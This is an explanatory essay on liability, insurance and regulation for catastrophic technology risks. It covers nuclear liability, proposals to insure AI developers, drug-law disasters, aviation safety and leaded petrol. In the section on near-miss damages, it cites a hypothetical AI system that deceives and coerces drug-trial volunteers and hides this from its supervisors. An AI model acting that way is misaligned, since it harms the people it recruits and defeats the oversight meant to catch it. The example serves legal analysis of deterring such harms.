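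Removing the cap would not by itself provide the money to pay for the damage. Japan, Germany and Switzerland set no limit on a reactor operator's liability. But Japan requires operators to hold financial security of just 120 billion yen, or less than $1 billion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. After Fukushima, the Japanese government had to provide financial support.

### What nuclear insurers did for safety

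Compulsory cover gave insurers a reason to inspect reactors closely. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the liability policies. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the pool sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and gives the owners its reports and recommendations. Because it is the only insurer and owners must buy cover, it doesn't risk competitors copying its research or customers leaving because they dislike its advice. Those risks often deter insurers in other industries from doing such work.

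Reactor owners also police one another. They insure their own property through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The pooled payments also give owners a reason to care about one another's plants, since an accident at any of them could cost every owner up to $166 million for each reactor it owns.

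It is hard to say how much insurers contributed to the industry's safety record, because federal inspectors worked at the same plants. Premiums alone can't have made plants much safer. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, so a 10 percent discount for good behaviour would have saved its owner $110,000. Inspections and pressure from other owners probably mattered more.

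### Adapting nuclear liability to AI

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar scheme for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It would cover "critical AI occurrences", which are events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The developer would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and no one else would be liable. It would also have to carry insurance. Trout would rely on the government for losses beyond what insurers could cover.

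Trout argues that a firm's own assets already cap what it can pay, so a higher liability cap backed by compulsory insurance is an improvement, even though a cap seems to invite carelessness. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would lead to more care. But for the firm in the example that could cause $10 trillion of harm, a fair premium for full cover up to $200 billion would be only $20 million a year. Halving the risk would save the firm $10 million, a tenth of the precaution's cost. That discount would not be enough to persuade the firm, so the insurer would have to demand the precaution as a condition of cover.

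In his 2025 article, Trout calls for an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks, not routine ones. He would like the few major developers to share one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns, since the developer would then still bear the risk.

Kierans and colleagues take a different lesson from nuclear power. They note that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself, and they put more weight on making developers document their safety decisions, with a federal body to certify them. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the plant's security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would similarly hold AI developers responsible for misuse of their systems. Lawmakers have not moved steadily in this direction, and the European Union abandoned its proposed AI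 Liability Directive in early 2025.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the nuclear model of capped liability for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an AI system safe at any level of capability. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

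Nobody can collect damages after the worst outcomes, so Weil proposes that courts award them after *near misses*, events that could have become disasters but did not. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

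Whether such awards would deter a firm depends on how often near misses happen. To charge the firm, which owns $50 billion, for all the harm it risks, courts would have to award an average of $1 billion a year. If it has one suitable near miss every ten years, each award must be $10 billion, which it can pay. If it has one every hundred years, each award must be $100 billion, which is twice what it owns, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly where decision-makers expect few such near misses.

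Weil also concedes that firms might prevent the smaller harms that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. A developer could train its system not to deceive people in drug trials and leave the underlying fault in place. He would therefore tie punitive damages to how much the precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk, which the court would also have to estimate.

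Courts would also have to change their rules. They now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI system could rarely prove, and they hesitate to award large multiples of the actual harm. In Weil's example, punitive damages are two hundred times compensatory damages. He thinks state courts have the power to make these changes, but that legislation is more likely.

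Even then, some harm would be too indirect for any court to trace. In Weil's example, a company publishes an AI model, foreign developers learn from it, and another company, hurrying to stay ahead of them, releases something dangerous. No court would hold the first company liable for the resulting harm.

Estimating the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen is harder still. Johnson discusses a particle collider that an American laboratory started in 2000. Physicists had first considered whether it could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Their report used a model that put the risk at no more than 1 in 10,000, and a second version changed this limit to 1 in 100,000. Punitive damages based on the second figure would be a tenth as large. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks earlier, at least implicitly, while a jury can study a system that has already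 failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate reliable.

Damages also do little to deter a firm that may fail before it has to pay them. A start-up that will go bankrupt if a rival beats it to market has little to lose by risking a lawsuit that would bankrupt it later. Trout adds that the most successful developers may be the ones who most underestimate the danger, because more cautious developers fall behind.

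Weil would require developers to carry insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. They would have to pay for the risk before using the system, and could not use it without either a policy or enough capital to cover the risk themselves. He acknowledges that this mixes liability with control in advance. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments bring in proper regulation.

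### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Insurers are still far from playing the part that Weil and Trout have in mind. Most of their exposure to AI is what Trout and colleagues call "silent coverage". An older policy against cyberattacks or professional mistakes may neither mention nor exclude AI, so the insurer may have to pay for damage an AI system causes without having charged for the risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses said it had a mature way of governing AI systems that act on their own.

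Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and a few to sell cover written for it, though the terms vary. Pricing is difficult because the technology changes faster than claims data build up. The largest claims also seem to be growing, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business uses, so a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The fires at the thousand factories in the earlier example were independent, so they did not carry this risk.

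Trout and colleagues, who include employees of large insurers and AI developers, think cover worth billions of dollars per customer is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from a failure at a company that supplies the underlying model. For society-wide disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer for the leading developers, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

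Trout and colleagues want these arrangements in place before the first catastrophe because of what happened to terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers withdrew their cover, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers pulled out in the same way.

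## How visible disasters produce regulation, and sometimes too much of it

Unlike courts, which deal with harm one case at a time, a legislature can change the rules for a whole industry at once. But legislators often leave a safety bill waiting for years until a disaster makes it urgent, as has happened twice in American drug law.

### The elixir of 1937

Doctors had for some time safely used sulfanilamide, an early drug against streptococcal infections, as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, then found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, and sent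 out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". It did not test whether the mixture was poisonous, and no law required it to. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Many victims had taken it for a sore throat, and they died of kidney failure after one to three weeks of severe pain. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide mixture had killed several people. The association identified the poison in its laboratory and warned the public through newspapers and radio.

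The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work recovering the drug. They went through thousands of sales slips and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities had jailed him. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that the company had made, and patients had already drunk the rest. The agency could seize the drug only because it was mislabelled. The company would have broken no law by selling it as a "solution", but the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

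By the FDA's account, a bill to replace the food and drug law of 1906 had already languished in Congress for five years. The two sides had settled most of their differences by 1937, but Congress still had not acted. The deaths sped up the bill and also changed it. Legislators added a section that required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938. The law still did not require a company to show that its drug worked, and the company could start selling it if the FDA failed to act on its application within sixty days.

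### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The second disaster happened mostly outside the United States. In 1956 the German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide, a sedative that seemed almost impossible to overdose on. Companies sold it in more than forty countries, and many women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 a Cincinnati company applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA as a medical officer. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann recounts that she found the evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical research, and sent the application back before the sixty-day review period ran out. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy.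 The company complained to her superiors, who backed her.

Meanwhile, doctors in several countries were seeing babies with missing or severely shortened limbs. The defect was normally so rare that a cluster of cases stood out, but the link to thalidomide was harder to spot because the mothers had taken the pills months before giving birth. Late in 1961 a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently made the connection, and the drug came off the German market at once. It had caused an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects and an unknown number of stillbirths.

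Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought prices were too high. A former company executive said at the hearings that some advertised products did not work, and Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required manufacturers to prove their drugs were effective. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it. The reporter Morton Mintz recalled in *Nieman Reports* that Kefauver's opponents gutted the bill in mid-1962 at a meeting the senator knew nothing about. One of Kefauver's aides then told Mintz about Kelsey, and the *Washington Post* ran his story on 15 July.

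A few earlier news reports on thalidomide had attracted little notice, but this one set off national coverage. It soon emerged that the Cincinnati company had given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors, supposedly for research. The doctors had given it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women. Seventeen babies in the United States were born with the defects, about ten of them because of these supplies. Congress passed the amendments unanimously on 2 October.

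The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the main changes. Manufacturers now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to report serious side effects after it went on sale. They could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had missed a deadline. Patients had to give informed consent before taking part in a drug study.

Requiring proof of effectiveness, the best-known of these changes, would not have stopped thalidomide, which seemed to work well as a sedative. The requirement came from the hearings on prices and advertising, but Congress passed it because of the scandal. The rules on consent and approval addressed the disaster more directly. Kelsey had used the 1938 law, passed after the first disaster, to keep thalidomide off the market, which limited the harm in the United States.

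### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for sudden, visible disasters like this, which put a danger on the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. He argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood coincide, and that a crisis can prompt the change. All three were present in 1938: the deaths, the pending bill and a reforming president.

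Thomas Birkland later defined the idea precisely enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, sets out his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time, which leaves an industry little chance to settle the matter quietly.

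The elixir deaths fit this definition well. Thalidomide fits it less well, because the birth defects accumulated over several years and Germans knew the cause months before most Americans had heard of the drug. Kefauver's staff made the disaster seem sudden by choosing when to tell the press.

Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much a disaster will change. His book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The damage from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska was easy to see, and Birkland found that public outrage ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, since its effects were hard to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

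Attention alone may not be enough to produce regulation. School shootings in the United States get much attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Covid-19 also dominated the news and Congress, but DeLeo and colleagues argued that it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it built up over weeks, experts had expected a pandemic, and the harm was not confined to one place. By early 2021 they saw little sign that the country had drawn lessons for similar hazards.

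A new law does not prove that anyone has learned from a disaster. Legislators often respond only by giving existing programmes more money, without checking whether those programmes work. Birkland later described his original theory of how events lead to learning as "rather mechanistic".

### When disasters change policy and when they do not

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to stricter standards and reorganised government agencies.

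*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), an early presentation of the project, lists conditions that make significant, rather than cosmetic, change more likely. One is that officials have already worked on a reform that opponents blocked, as with both drug laws. Others are severe harm with clear victims and villains, and a persuasive story about what went wrong. A series of similar events keeps up the pressure and gives experts time to refine their proposals. People must also feel that the disaster could have happened to them. They can feel this even about a distant disaster, which helps explain why Congress acted on a drug that had done most of its damage abroad. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener 2014) adds that the same event may cause more outrage in a safer society, where people have come to expect better.

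In the book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues also give exceptions. Mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant change in American regulation, while Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990 without a preceding crisis. The editors mostly chose cases where some change followed, so their work can explain how disasters lead to regulation but not how often they do.

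Legislators have only a short time to act while the public is paying attention, but Balleisen found that establishing the causes of a crisis and putting new policies into effect often takes a decade or more. A bill drafted before the disaster can avoid this delay, provided that it deals with the right problem. Balleisen and colleagues recommend a different remedy, a permanent body of expert investigators who keep working after the public has lost interest. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

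### Aviation, the best case

Airlines have been getting safer for half a century. The MIT researcher Arnold Barnett measures the risk as the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die on it. MIT News reports his worldwide figures in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
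| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 in all, roughly halving every decade. More recent figures from the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), also fell, from one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Single years vary much more. Deaths on board rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, mainly because of two crashes.

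Barnett credits better technology, training, and the work of regulators and investigators. Commercial motives also helped, as in the case of the Comet. Aviation also benefits because crews and regulators can learn from accidents that almost happened.

In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2017), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of United's experience but had no system for passing it on to other airlines. In 1976 the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System to fill this gap.

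Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can confidentially report their own mistakes and close calls to NASA. NASA collects and analyses the reports as a neutral party because people might not confess to the FAA, which can punish them. The FAA pays for the system and, according to NASA, offers those who report some immunity from penalties. NASA shares what it learns so that airlines and regulators can change a procedure before anyone dies. The system has received more than two million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

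Good safety reports do not help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators searched data from a voluntary reporting system and, FlightGlobal reported, found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close near that airport. The FAA could have looked at the same data at any time. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the collision partly on the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and on its failure to review the data or act on earlier recommendations.

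It took the crash for House and Senate negotiators to agree, in November 2026, to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that they were still discussing the rules for military aircraft.

Some countries also learn less from crashes than others. From 2018 to 2022, the risk per boarding in the group of countries with the weakest records was 36.5 times that in the safest group. International rules oblige governments to investigate crashes, but IATA found that they had completed only 63 percent of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and 19 percent in Africa.

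### What the successes have in common

The victims in these cases could be identified. One doctor, A.S. Calhoun, lost six patients to the elixir, including one of his best friends, and wrote publicly of his anguish. An airline has a list of everyone on board. Nobody had to infer the deaths from statistics, and no manufacturer could plausibly deny them.

There were also few steps between cause and harm. A laboratory needed only one bottle of elixir to find the poison, and a crash leaves wreckage and recordings. Thalidomide involved more steps, and doctors took five years to trace the injuries to the drug, even though they were rare and striking. If the drug had slightly raised the rate of a common illness, doctors might have taken much longer.

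Survivors and bereaved families could then pressure their own government. The mother of a girl who had taken the elixir wrote to President Roosevelt, asking him to prevent such sales. The British family poisoned by American apples in the 1920s, by contrast, had no vote in the United States.

Aviation also provides many similar events to learn from. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents, most of them without deaths. If a new procedure fails, investigators will probably find out while the losses are still small. Drug regulators had fewer disasters to learn from, and Congress took 24 years to close the gaps it had left in 1938.

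### Availability cascades

Victims who are easy to picture can also draw far more attention to a danger than its size warrants. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. It leads them to neglect disasters that have never happened and to overestimate the risk of those that are constantly in the news.

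*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 2007, first published in 1999) explains how this habit can spread through a society. Suppose two residents of a street each have weak evidence that their water is unsafe, and say so. A third has weak evidence that it is safe, but reasonably decides that two people are more likely to be right than one, and joins them. A fourth then hears three people agree, although only two had evidence of danger. This is called an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people publicly go along with a view they privately doubt, because they want approval or fear blame. An *availability cascade* combines the two. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily examples come to mind, and the more plausible the danger seems.

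Activists, companies and officials can start such a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs" and say their motives may be generous or selfish. Environmental groups publicise disasters to win tighter rules, and businesses publicise huge damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Kefauver's aide did much the same when he went to the *Post*.

Love Canal and Alar are two of their main examples of costly error. Love Canal was a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal where a company had buried chemical waste. In 1978, after residents complained of chemicals seeping into their homes, the state declared a health emergency. The authorities eventually moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up old waste sites across the country. Residents who could not test their own risk had reason to rely on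 their neighbours' fears, and anyone who questioned the danger could seem indifferent to sick children.

Alar was a chemical that kept apples on the tree longer. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* told a national audience that it could give children cancer. Apple sales fell, and within months the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food. A school board that thought the risk was tiny might still have taken apples off the menu, since nobody would have blamed it for being too careful.

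Kuran and Sunstein think some cascades are useful because they force a government to face a problem it has long ignored. The alarms over Love Canal and Alar also had some basis. Love Canal did contain poisonous waste, and government scientists already suspected that Alar could cause cancer, so the dispute was about how large the risks were. Even a mistaken alarm can be useful, as the arsenic scare of 1925 was. But the strength of public feeling is a poor measure of a risk. Kuran and Sunstein would therefore give civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and set up a public database of scientific findings on risks.

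### Nuclear power

If the regulation of nuclear power is an overcorrection, it may be the most harmful one. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson compares deaths from the three best-known reactor accidents with deaths from respiratory illness caused by American coal-fired power stations.

| Cause | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None |
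| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 35 soon afterwards, and about 4,000 later from cancer |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Almost none from radiation, and about 50 from the evacuation |
| American coal power in 2004 | 23,600 |
| American coal power in 2010 | 13,200 |

Parson imagines replacing every American coal plant with Soviet reactors of the Chernobyl type, along with their operators and emergency procedures. He says the country could then have up to three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. Compared with 2010, the switch would save about 5,000 lives if there were two such disasters a year, but only about 1,100 if there were three. The Soviet Union had about a dozen of these reactors and one such disaster in its history.

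Birkland's theory helps explain why people fear reactors more than coal plants. A meltdown happens at a known time and place, and the news spreads quickly. Coal smoke kills people in thousands of towns, and no doctor can say which patients would have lived without it. If fear of accidents led a country to build coal plants instead of reactors, the policy would have killed people whom nobody counted as its victims. Regulators did still act on coal, and tighter controls helped cut the deaths by 44 percent in six years.

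Deaths are also an incomplete measure of the harm. The Fukushima disaster was enormously expensive, and the radiation killed so few people partly because the authorities had evacuated whole communities.

The opposing view, which Parson largely shares, is that reactors have killed few people because governments controlled them so strictly. Engineers cannot foresee every way a complex plant might fail, so they build in several layers of protection, hoping that one will hold if another fails. The plants are easier to supervise because a fairly small number of expert organisations run them. Hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle, because everyone can imagine what could happen without them. Chernobyl, by far the deadliest of the three accidents, had a dangerous design, poorly trained operators and a badly managed emergency.

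Strict regulation could have made reactors safe and still have gone too far. Suppose the first $1 billion that a country spends on reactor safety prevents 1,000 deaths, and the second prevents one. The rules would have given the reactors an excellent safety record, but the second billion would have saved more lives if the country had spent it on cleaning up coal plants. To show that regulation was excessive, critics would have to compare the costs and benefits of particular rules rather than total deaths. Parson accepts that some of the precautions may be too expensive or ineffective, but he does not estimate how many.

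A low death toll is also weaker evidence of safety for reactors than for airliners. There are tens of millions of flights a year, so a serious fault soon shows up in the figures, but a reactor disaster might be so rare that several decades without one would prove little. Parson acknowledges this, though he thinks the many smaller failures at nuclear plants give some assurance. He thinks the most serious unresolved risks are the disposal of highly radioactive waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, neither of which is yet under similarly strict control.

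## Harms that become clear only after a technology is widespread

Doctors connected the elixir of 1937 to its victims within weeks because many people died quickly and in the same unusual way. Other products do their damage slowly and spread it thinly over whole populations, and millions of people depend on them before anyone can prove the harm. The American chemist Thomas Midgley developed two such products at General Motors, leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that replaced ammonia in refrigerators. Leaded petrol stayed on sale somewhere in the world for 99 years after the first warning. Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after scientists warned that they could damage the ozone layer.

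### The knowledge-control dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such harms are hard to correct, a problem called the *knowledge-control dilemma*. While a technology is new, a government could easily change or stop it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

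A technology becomes costly to control as people build their lives and businesses around it. Drivers buy cars designed for a certain fuel, refineries invest in making it, and workers and shareholders come to rely on the sales. These groups then resist a change that would have cost them little at the start.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and avoid relying on a few very large installations. A country with many small power stations of different kinds can abandon one kind more cheaply than one that relies on a few giant plants. He also thought experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they knew much about the technology itself.

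In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson argues that industrial democracies have done much better than the starkest version of the dilemma suggests. To explain why some risks are easier to manage than others, he separates how well people understand a harm from how well they can control it.

| Type of risk | Example | Knowledge of the harm | Capacity to control it |
|---|---|---|---|
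| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Known pollutants from a new engine | Good | Contested at first, usually sufficient later |
| Complex system with built-in precautions | Nuclear power, aviation | Limited | Strong |
| Scientific experiments | Early gene-splicing research | Very limited | Very strong, since funders can halt the work |
| Newly identified mechanism of harm | Ozone depletion | Disputed at first | Weak at first |
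| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones and driving | Limited | Weak |
| Loosely defined technology | Nanotechnology | Very limited | Weak, since rules can miss their target |

A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. We may not know how many people will buy a new engine, but chemists already know what the pollutants in its exhaust do. Parson finds that people who want controls on such products often fail in their first attempt or two, but tend to succeed later, as the pollution grows and engineers show that they can reduce it at moderate cost. Like Morone and Woodhouse, he adds that late correction works only if nature has not collapsed or suffered permanent damage by then.

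Regulators have had more trouble when the mechanism of harm was newly discovered. Parson's examples include smog from car exhaust, the build-up of DDT in animals, acid rain and ozone depletion. Scientists need time to check a new claim, and companies whose sales it threatens join the debate. Governments may also lack the legal powers to act. These problems have gradually come under control, but more slowly and with more conflict than problems whose mechanisms people already understood. Parson therefore expects a new mechanism of harm to predict delay better than a new technology does. He compares the cases qualitatively and does not measure the delays.

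### Leaded petrol: the warnings

In the early 1920s, General Motors had a powerful new engine that knocked because its fuel ignited too early. Thomas Midgley, a GM engineer, found that adding tetraethyl lead to the petrol stopped the knocking. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the company about the danger. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted that nobody had collected experimental data.

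*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, covers this history. It is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume series on hazards that governments were slow to control. Herbert Needleman was a party to the dispute, since his research on children became part of the case against lead and the industry attacked him for it.

In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, began to hallucinate. Five died and 35 others had severe symptoms. At least six more workers had died at two other sites. The companies blamed the workers' carelessness and said that the public, who would be exposed to the lead only through exhaust, faced no risk.

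The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925, where much of the argument was about which side had the burden of proof. Several physicians said that the companies should keep the petrol off the market until they had shown it to be safe, while the industry wanted the physicians to show that it was dangerous. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

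When nobody has good evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses. The benefits of leaded petrol were already measurable, while the suspected harm would take years to appear. Emery Hayhurst, a public health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, said that 27 months of sales would have revealed any poisoning. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, answered this kind of reasoning 55 years before Collingridge's book, predicting that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

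A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might lead to a different conclusion. It urged the government to keep investigating, but the Public Health Service never did the research.

The companies had an alternative to lead in alcohol, which also prevented knocking. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol. He praised alcohol as clean-burning, although he estimated that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. By 1925, after investing in lead, he and his employer were telling the public that no alternative existed. The Surgeon General had planned to discuss alternatives at the conference, but it ended in less than seven hours without any discussion of them.

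Leaded petrol is therefore an awkward example of Collingridge's dilemma. People knew in 1925 that lead was a poison, that it accumulated in the body and that another additive worked, but not how much harm small doses would do. Parson's scheme allows for this, because he counts a mechanism as new if a known poison does harm through it at levels that people had thought safe.

### Forty years of industry science

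According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of tetraethyl lead for the next forty years. The leading researcher was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the companies had founded. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant who did not. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that some lead was natural and harmless. Kehoe later accepted the criticism that the second group had also worked in a contaminated plant, and he looked for people with no exposure. He chose farmers outside Mexico City, found lead in them too, and took this as confirmation of his original conclusion.

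A comparison between groups can miss a harm that affects all of them equally. Suppose lead lowers the IQ of every child in a country by five points. A researcher who compares children in one town with those in the next will find no difference and may conclude that lead is harmless. To detect the harm, the researcher would have to compare these children with people who lived before the pollution or beyond its reach.

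The geochemist Clair Patterson found such a comparison while trying to measure the age of the Earth. Lead kept contaminating his samples, so he learned to keep his work extremely clean and then asked where the lead came from. He examined Greenland ice, tuna from the deep Pacific and ancient mummies. He and his colleagues showed that people now carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. In 1965 Patterson argued that Kehoe's levels were typical but not natural. Representatives of Ethyl offered him research money, which he refused. The Public Health Service then did not renew his contract, and the American Petroleum Institute ended another.

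Kehoe's mistake was one that any scientist could have made. It lasted for decades because no independently funded laboratory was checking his work.

### How lead left petrol

The use of lead in petrol ended because of catalytic converters as well as health evidence. In 1970 General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol but had since sold its share of Ethyl, announced that it would fit the converters to meet the new Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in them, so the company now needed unleaded petrol. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in lead to protect health. Ethyl and the chemical company DuPont sued and won, but in 1976 an appeals court reversed the decision. It held that regulation under this law should come before the harm it was meant to prevent, which in effect moved the burden of proof away from the agency.

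In 1983 Britain began pressing for unleaded petrol after a public campaign about children's health, while Germany wanted catalytic converters because air pollution was killing its forests. The two governments reached the same policy for different reasons, and the European Community might otherwise have acted later or not at all.

The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995. In 2002, 117 countries were still using it, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). UNEP then led a campaign that helped governments test people's blood for lead, upgrade refineries and overcome resistance from fuel dealers. In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

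### Measuring the damage

Lead levels in people's blood fell as leaded petrol was phased out. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026), in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, tested 47 hair samples from Utah dating from 1916 to 2024, including childhood locks that families had kept. The average lead level in the hair fell about a hundredfold from the 1970s to the 2020s. The sample is small, and the closure of two local lead smelters contributed to the fall.

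Scientists also lowered their estimates of how much lead was harmful. American health officials reduced the level of concern for children from 60 micrograms per deciliter of blood in the 1960s to 10 by the early 1990s. They now intervene at 3.5, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. In the late 1970s, nearly 80 percent of young American children had more than 10, but most of them were below the 1960s level of concern.

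Needleman's 1979 study measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and found lower IQ in those with more lead. A later analysis that pooled seven studies linked a rise in blood lead from below 1 microgram to 10 with a loss of about six IQ points. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure as small children, and that lead had cost the US population about 824 million IQ points by 2015. That is an average of between two and three points a person, too few to notice in a particular child.

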